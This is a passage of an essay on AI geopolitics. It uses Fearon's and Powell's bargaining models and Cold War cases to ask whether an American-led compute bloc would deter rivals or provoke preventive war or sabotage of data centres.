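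In a talk at the Hudson Institute in January 2026, Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, said, "We want everyone on the American stack." He didn't say that this would prevent war, and he called it naive to have assumed that economic integration would bring stability. The suggestion that Pax Silica would bring peace comes mostly from its name. The Atlantic Council notes that "pax" with a modifier, as in Pax Romana, means peace under a dominant power, and it doubts that AI has been a stabilizing influence so far.

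A bloc's dominance can keep the peace only if its lead is so large that a challenge looks hopeless, and lasting enough that rivals don't simply wait for it to shrink. Rivals must also be able to see the lead and prefer joining the bloc to fighting it. The Elcano Royal Institute estimates the American lead in chips at six to eighteen months, at most half of the three years in Amodei's comparison. Joining would be especially hard for China, because Amodei's bloc requires members to reject AI-powered repression, which would require the Chinese Communist Party to change how it governs. Current Affairs calls his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic.

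The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy would be a mistake even if it kept other countries from acting. He thinks nobody knows how to control the systems that the winner would build.

Even if dominance would keep the peace once a bloc had it, rivals can see it coming and may try to stop it.

### Why a declining state might fight now

War is destructive, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is that a rising state can't bind itself to a promise. It may offer generous terms today, but nobody can make it keep them once it's stronger. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) models when this leads to a preventive attack.

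Let p be the declining state's chance of winning a war now, and p′ its chance later. (In the earlier deterrence calculation, p was the chance that a supplier responds.) Let c be its cost of war and d, between 0 and 1, the weight it gives the future. Everything the two states are disputing is worth 1 in total.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect p − c. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it today is everything in dispute, which adds 1 − d. From then on the rising state will offer only enough to make fighting not worthwhile, p′ − c, which counts with weight d. The declining state therefore fights now if

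p − c > (1 − d) + d(p′ − c).

With d = 0.9, c = 0.1 and p = 0.6, fighting is worth 0.50 to the state. If it expects p′ to be 0.4, waiting is worth 0.37, so it fights. If it expects p′ to be 0.55, waiting is worth 0.505, so it waits. The two options are worth the same when p′ is about 0.54, so an expected drop of six percentage points from p is enough to make the state fight.

If the rival believes Amodei's comparison with the swordsmen and puts p′ at 0.1, waiting is worth 0.10. Fighting now is worth 0.15 even to a state with only a one-in-four chance of winning, so it would rather fight than wait. A rival therefore has more reason to prevent a lead the more it is convinced that the lead would be decisive.

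The motive to act early can exist even when both states know exactly what the other wants, unlike the spiral in which each side mistakes the other's precautions for aggression. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later and need not fear an attack. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army, and Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk war, though it probably didn't cause the war by itself.

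Robert Powell (2006) generalised the result, showing that peace breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the two sides save by not fighting. When both states care a great deal about the future, the shift has to exceed about 11 percentage points if war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, and 33 points if it would destroy a quarter. If war would destroy half, the shift would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. By this rule, two states that could ruin each other with nuclear weapons have no reason to start a full-scale preventive war, however fast one is rising.

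Powell's rule allows a larger shift in power before war than Fearon's because Powell lets the declining state make the offers, so it keeps what both sides save by avoiding war, whereas in Fearon's version the rising state keeps those savings. With the numbers above and a war that destroys a tenth of the stakes, Powell's declining state would tolerate a fall from 0.6 to about 0.43 before fighting, compared with 0.54 in Fearon's version. A leading bloc that left its rival a good share of the gains would therefore be safer, provided the rival believed the offer would last.

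A bloc that builds its lead gradually also gives its rival less reason to act in any particular year. If war would destroy a tenth of the stakes, a 20-point drop in the rival's chance of winning meets Powell's condition for war if it happens in one step, but not if it happens in four steps of 5 points.

Fearon's model also suggests that the rising state can avoid being attacked by limiting its own strength or handing some of it over. He sees an example in the European custom of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory let others gain some too.

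### What pooled compute does to the balance

A rival's p′ depends on how much a bloc adds to the leader's computing power, how much it takes from the rival's, and how much computing power helps win wars.

Pooling compute with partners adds little to the American lead over China. The Carnegie Endowment puts the American share of advanced AI clusters at almost three-quarters. If, for illustration, the partners have another 10 per cent and China has 15, adding the partners' share raises the advantage over China from 5 to 1 to about 5.7 to 1. If the bloc's export controls halved China's share instead, the United States alone would be ahead by 10 to 1. Partners therefore change the balance mainly by refusing to sell to China, and for that purpose the Dutch and Japanese makers of chipmaking machines matter more than data-centre campuses in the Gulf.

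Japan's attack in 1941 suggests that denying a rival a vital resource can push it to act early. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina that July, the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect cut off its oil, as did Britain and the Dutch government in exile. Japan had bought most of its oil from America and had less than two years' supply in storage. Its naval leaders argued that the fleet would only get weaker if they waited, and Japan attacked in December. It was a declining state whose odds were already poor, and it expected them to get worse soon. But Japan was already at war in China, and the embargo was a response to its expansion.

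China is far less exposed than Japan was. It makes its own AI chips, though worse ones, and Washington lets Nvidia sell it the H200. Those sales shrink the American lead, but they also make a Chinese attack less attractive. A government therefore has to give up some of its lead to reduce its rival's motive to attack.

Nobody knows how much military power a given lead in compute would bring, so much depends on what leaders believe. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND argued in a 2025 paper on advanced AI that pursuing dominance could be destabilizing whether or not anyone achieves it, because belief in a first-mover advantage may matter as much as the technology. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence, finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to developing it. AI executives' predictions may strengthen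 the belief that moving first brings an advantage.

The leading state could also be the one that feels it is declining. In 1953, when the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely would "either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. According to Powell, Eisenhower appears to have considered attacking before the Soviet arsenal grew. He didn't attack, but if China were catching up in AI, some Americans might argue for attacking early for the same reason.

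The danger also depends on whether rivals can see each other's progress. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces a paper by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who treat large, fast shifts in power as the result of decisions to arm. They argue that a state will usually drop an arms programme if its rival can see it and would attack. War becomes likelier when the rival has to guess. Satellites can spot a one-gigawatt campus years before it opens, but they can't detect a better training method, which could also shift the balance of power a long way.

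### Sabotage as a deterrent

Nuclear powers have less destructive ways to stop a rival's data centre than full-scale war. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tries to dominate AI, its rivals disable the project. They might begin with spying, move to covert cyberattacks on training runs, and finally bomb data centres. Each state expects this, so none tries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the AI superpowers are already in this position, and they want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and keeping data centres away from cities.

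Powell's rule helps explain the appeal of sabotage. If an act destroys only 1 per cent of what is at stake, a shift in power of about one percentage point is enough to justify it. This is worrying because small shifts happen all the time. The rule also assumes that fighting settles the dispute permanently, while sabotage usually only delays a rival. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed many more.

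Critics have focused on the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, each side can wait because it can still retaliate after an attack, but a state that relies on sabotage has to strike before its rival succeeds, so it is always under pressure to act early. The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made this point in a 2025 commentary and doubted that sabotage could reliably stop a determined project. The forecaster Peter Wildeford added that governments would struggle to tell how far a rival had got and that nobody has defined what counts as a bid for dominance. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, a training run for a dangerous model looks much like one for a harmless model.

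Defenders can answer that nuclear deterrence also had vague limits and still worked, and that states will be tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone approves. The second point is convincing as a prediction, but it doesn't show that the result will be stable. A Chinese government that thought Washington was a year from a decisive system, but couldn't confirm this or rule it out, would have to choose between a covert attack that might fail and a bombing raid on American soil that could start a nuclear war.

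Partner states would be safer for a rival to strike than the United States itself. A rival could bomb a campus in the Gulf or cut off Taiwan's chip plants. Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites show that data centres are easy to damage, but Iran wasn't trying to slow down American AI, and its strikes barely did so.

### Whether spreading data centres protects them

A bloc can guard against a disabling strike by spreading its compute among many hosts, so that no single attack can destroy it all. Whether this works depends on how well the hosts defend their sites.

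Suppose a bloc keeps its compute at one site, which an attacker has a 70 per cent chance of destroying. If the bloc splits the same compute among ten equally well-defended sites, and the attacker has to destroy at least eight to stop the work, the attacker's chance of success falls to 38 per cent. But if the hosts defend their sites less well, so that each strike has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding, the attacker's overall chance rises to 99 per cent, and the bloc is worse off than it would be with a single well-defended site.

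That calculation treats each strike as independent and leaves out politics. An attacker that hits ten countries makes ten enemies. But a rival that only wants to slow or punish the bloc doesn't have to hit eight sites. It can pick the one with the weakest defences and the host least able to hit back.

Answering users' requests is easy to spread across many sites because each request needs only a few machines. Training a leading model is harder to disperse because it uses tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and splitting them among distant sites slows the work unless the links are very fast. Companies are learning to train across several sites, but they have mostly done so over short distances inside the United States. If the most advanced training stays there, a rival could destroy every hosted data centre and leave the bloc's lead in developing models largely intact.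 So foreign sites add little protection against a disabling strike, but they give an attacker more places to hurt the supplier without attacking its territory.

More hosts also mean more copies of valuable models and more people with access to them, which makes theft easier. Washington worries that theft would erode the American lead, but a rival that can become competitive again by stealing models has less reason to attack.

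### Whether to bomb China's nuclear plants, 1963–64

In the early 1960s China was close to testing an atomic bomb, and the United States had to decide whether to stop its rival from getting one. Officials feared a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power. In July 1963 President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. The US military drew up options that included air strikes and a blockade.

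Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear plants. In studies he wrote in 1963 and 1964, he judged that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the military balance, since the United States would keep an overwhelming advantage. He also judged that bombing would delay the programme by a few years at most, and that American intelligence might not know about every plant. On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They would still consider acting with Moscow, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

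The test proved Robert Johnson right to doubt the intelligence. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that they thought wasn't yet producing any. A strike on the supposed source of the plutonium would have missed the material for the first bomb.

In Fearon's terms, American leaders decided that p′ would be close to p. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, working from declassified documents, show that political risk also weighed heavily. An election was weeks away, and the president was campaigning as the candidate who would keep the country out of a bigger war. In 1969, after border clashes with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow struck Chinese nuclear facilities. The Americans made clear that they opposed a strike, and none came.

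This record is encouraging, but it comes from states that were far ahead and expected to stay ahead. China would be in a different position if it thought an American-led bloc was about to make its armed forces obsolete. States have attacked nuclear programmes when the target had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and the United States did in Iran in 2025. If that pattern holds for AI, a host with a large AI campus and no nuclear weapons runs more risk of a preventive strike than either supplier.

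### West German nuclear weapons and the Berlin crisis

Soviet alarm about West Germany in the late 1950s is a closer parallel to a compute bloc, because a supplier was giving a partner a powerful technology and a rival feared what the partner would do with it. In December 1957 NATO agreed to stockpile American nuclear warheads in Europe for allies to use in a war. In March 1958 the West German parliament voted to equip the army with weapons that could deliver them. Officially the United States kept control of the warheads, but its custody was sometimes loose, with nuclear-armed planes standing ready on allied runways under light American guard.

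West Germany also had reasons to want change, since it did not recognise East Germany or accept Germany's new eastern border. In November 1958 Khrushchev demanded that the Western powers leave West Berlin within six months. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, who dates Europe's stable peace to around 1963, argues that Khrushchev pressed on Berlin, where the West was weakest, mainly to make Washington keep nuclear weapons out of German hands.

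Other historians put more weight on East Germany's survival. Its citizens were leaving through Berlin by the hundreds of thousands, and its leader, Walter Ulbricht, kept pressing Moscow to stop them. The Berlin Wall ended the exodus in August 1961, but the crisis continued into 1962, which suggests that refugees were not the only problem. That doesn't prove Trachtenberg right, because Khrushchev also wanted the West to recognise East Germany. But Soviet leaders complained about German nuclear weapons often enough, in private as well as in public, that they probably did fear them.

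The Soviet Union tried to keep West Germany from getting the bomb by threatening West Berlin, an exposed outpost that the United States had promised to defend, and came close to war there. It never attacked West Germany itself. If the same motive affects China, it may respond with pressure on Taiwan or a blockade rather than an attack on the country gaining the technology.

The settlement came about because Washington was willing to limit what its partner got, much as in Fearon's remedy. West Germany signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, and American troops stayed to protect it, so it had less need for nuclear weapons of its own. This reassured both Moscow and the West Germans, although Bonn resented it.

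A supplier of compute could try something similar by promising to protect its partners while barring them from using its chips to develop offensive cyberweapons or autonomous weapons. But China would have to be able to check that the partners complied. Inspectors can look for a reactor or an enrichment plant, and Moscow could see that West Germany had neither an enrichment industry nor a test site. A ministry that trains a cyberweapon on rented servers, however, may leave no trace that an outsider could find.
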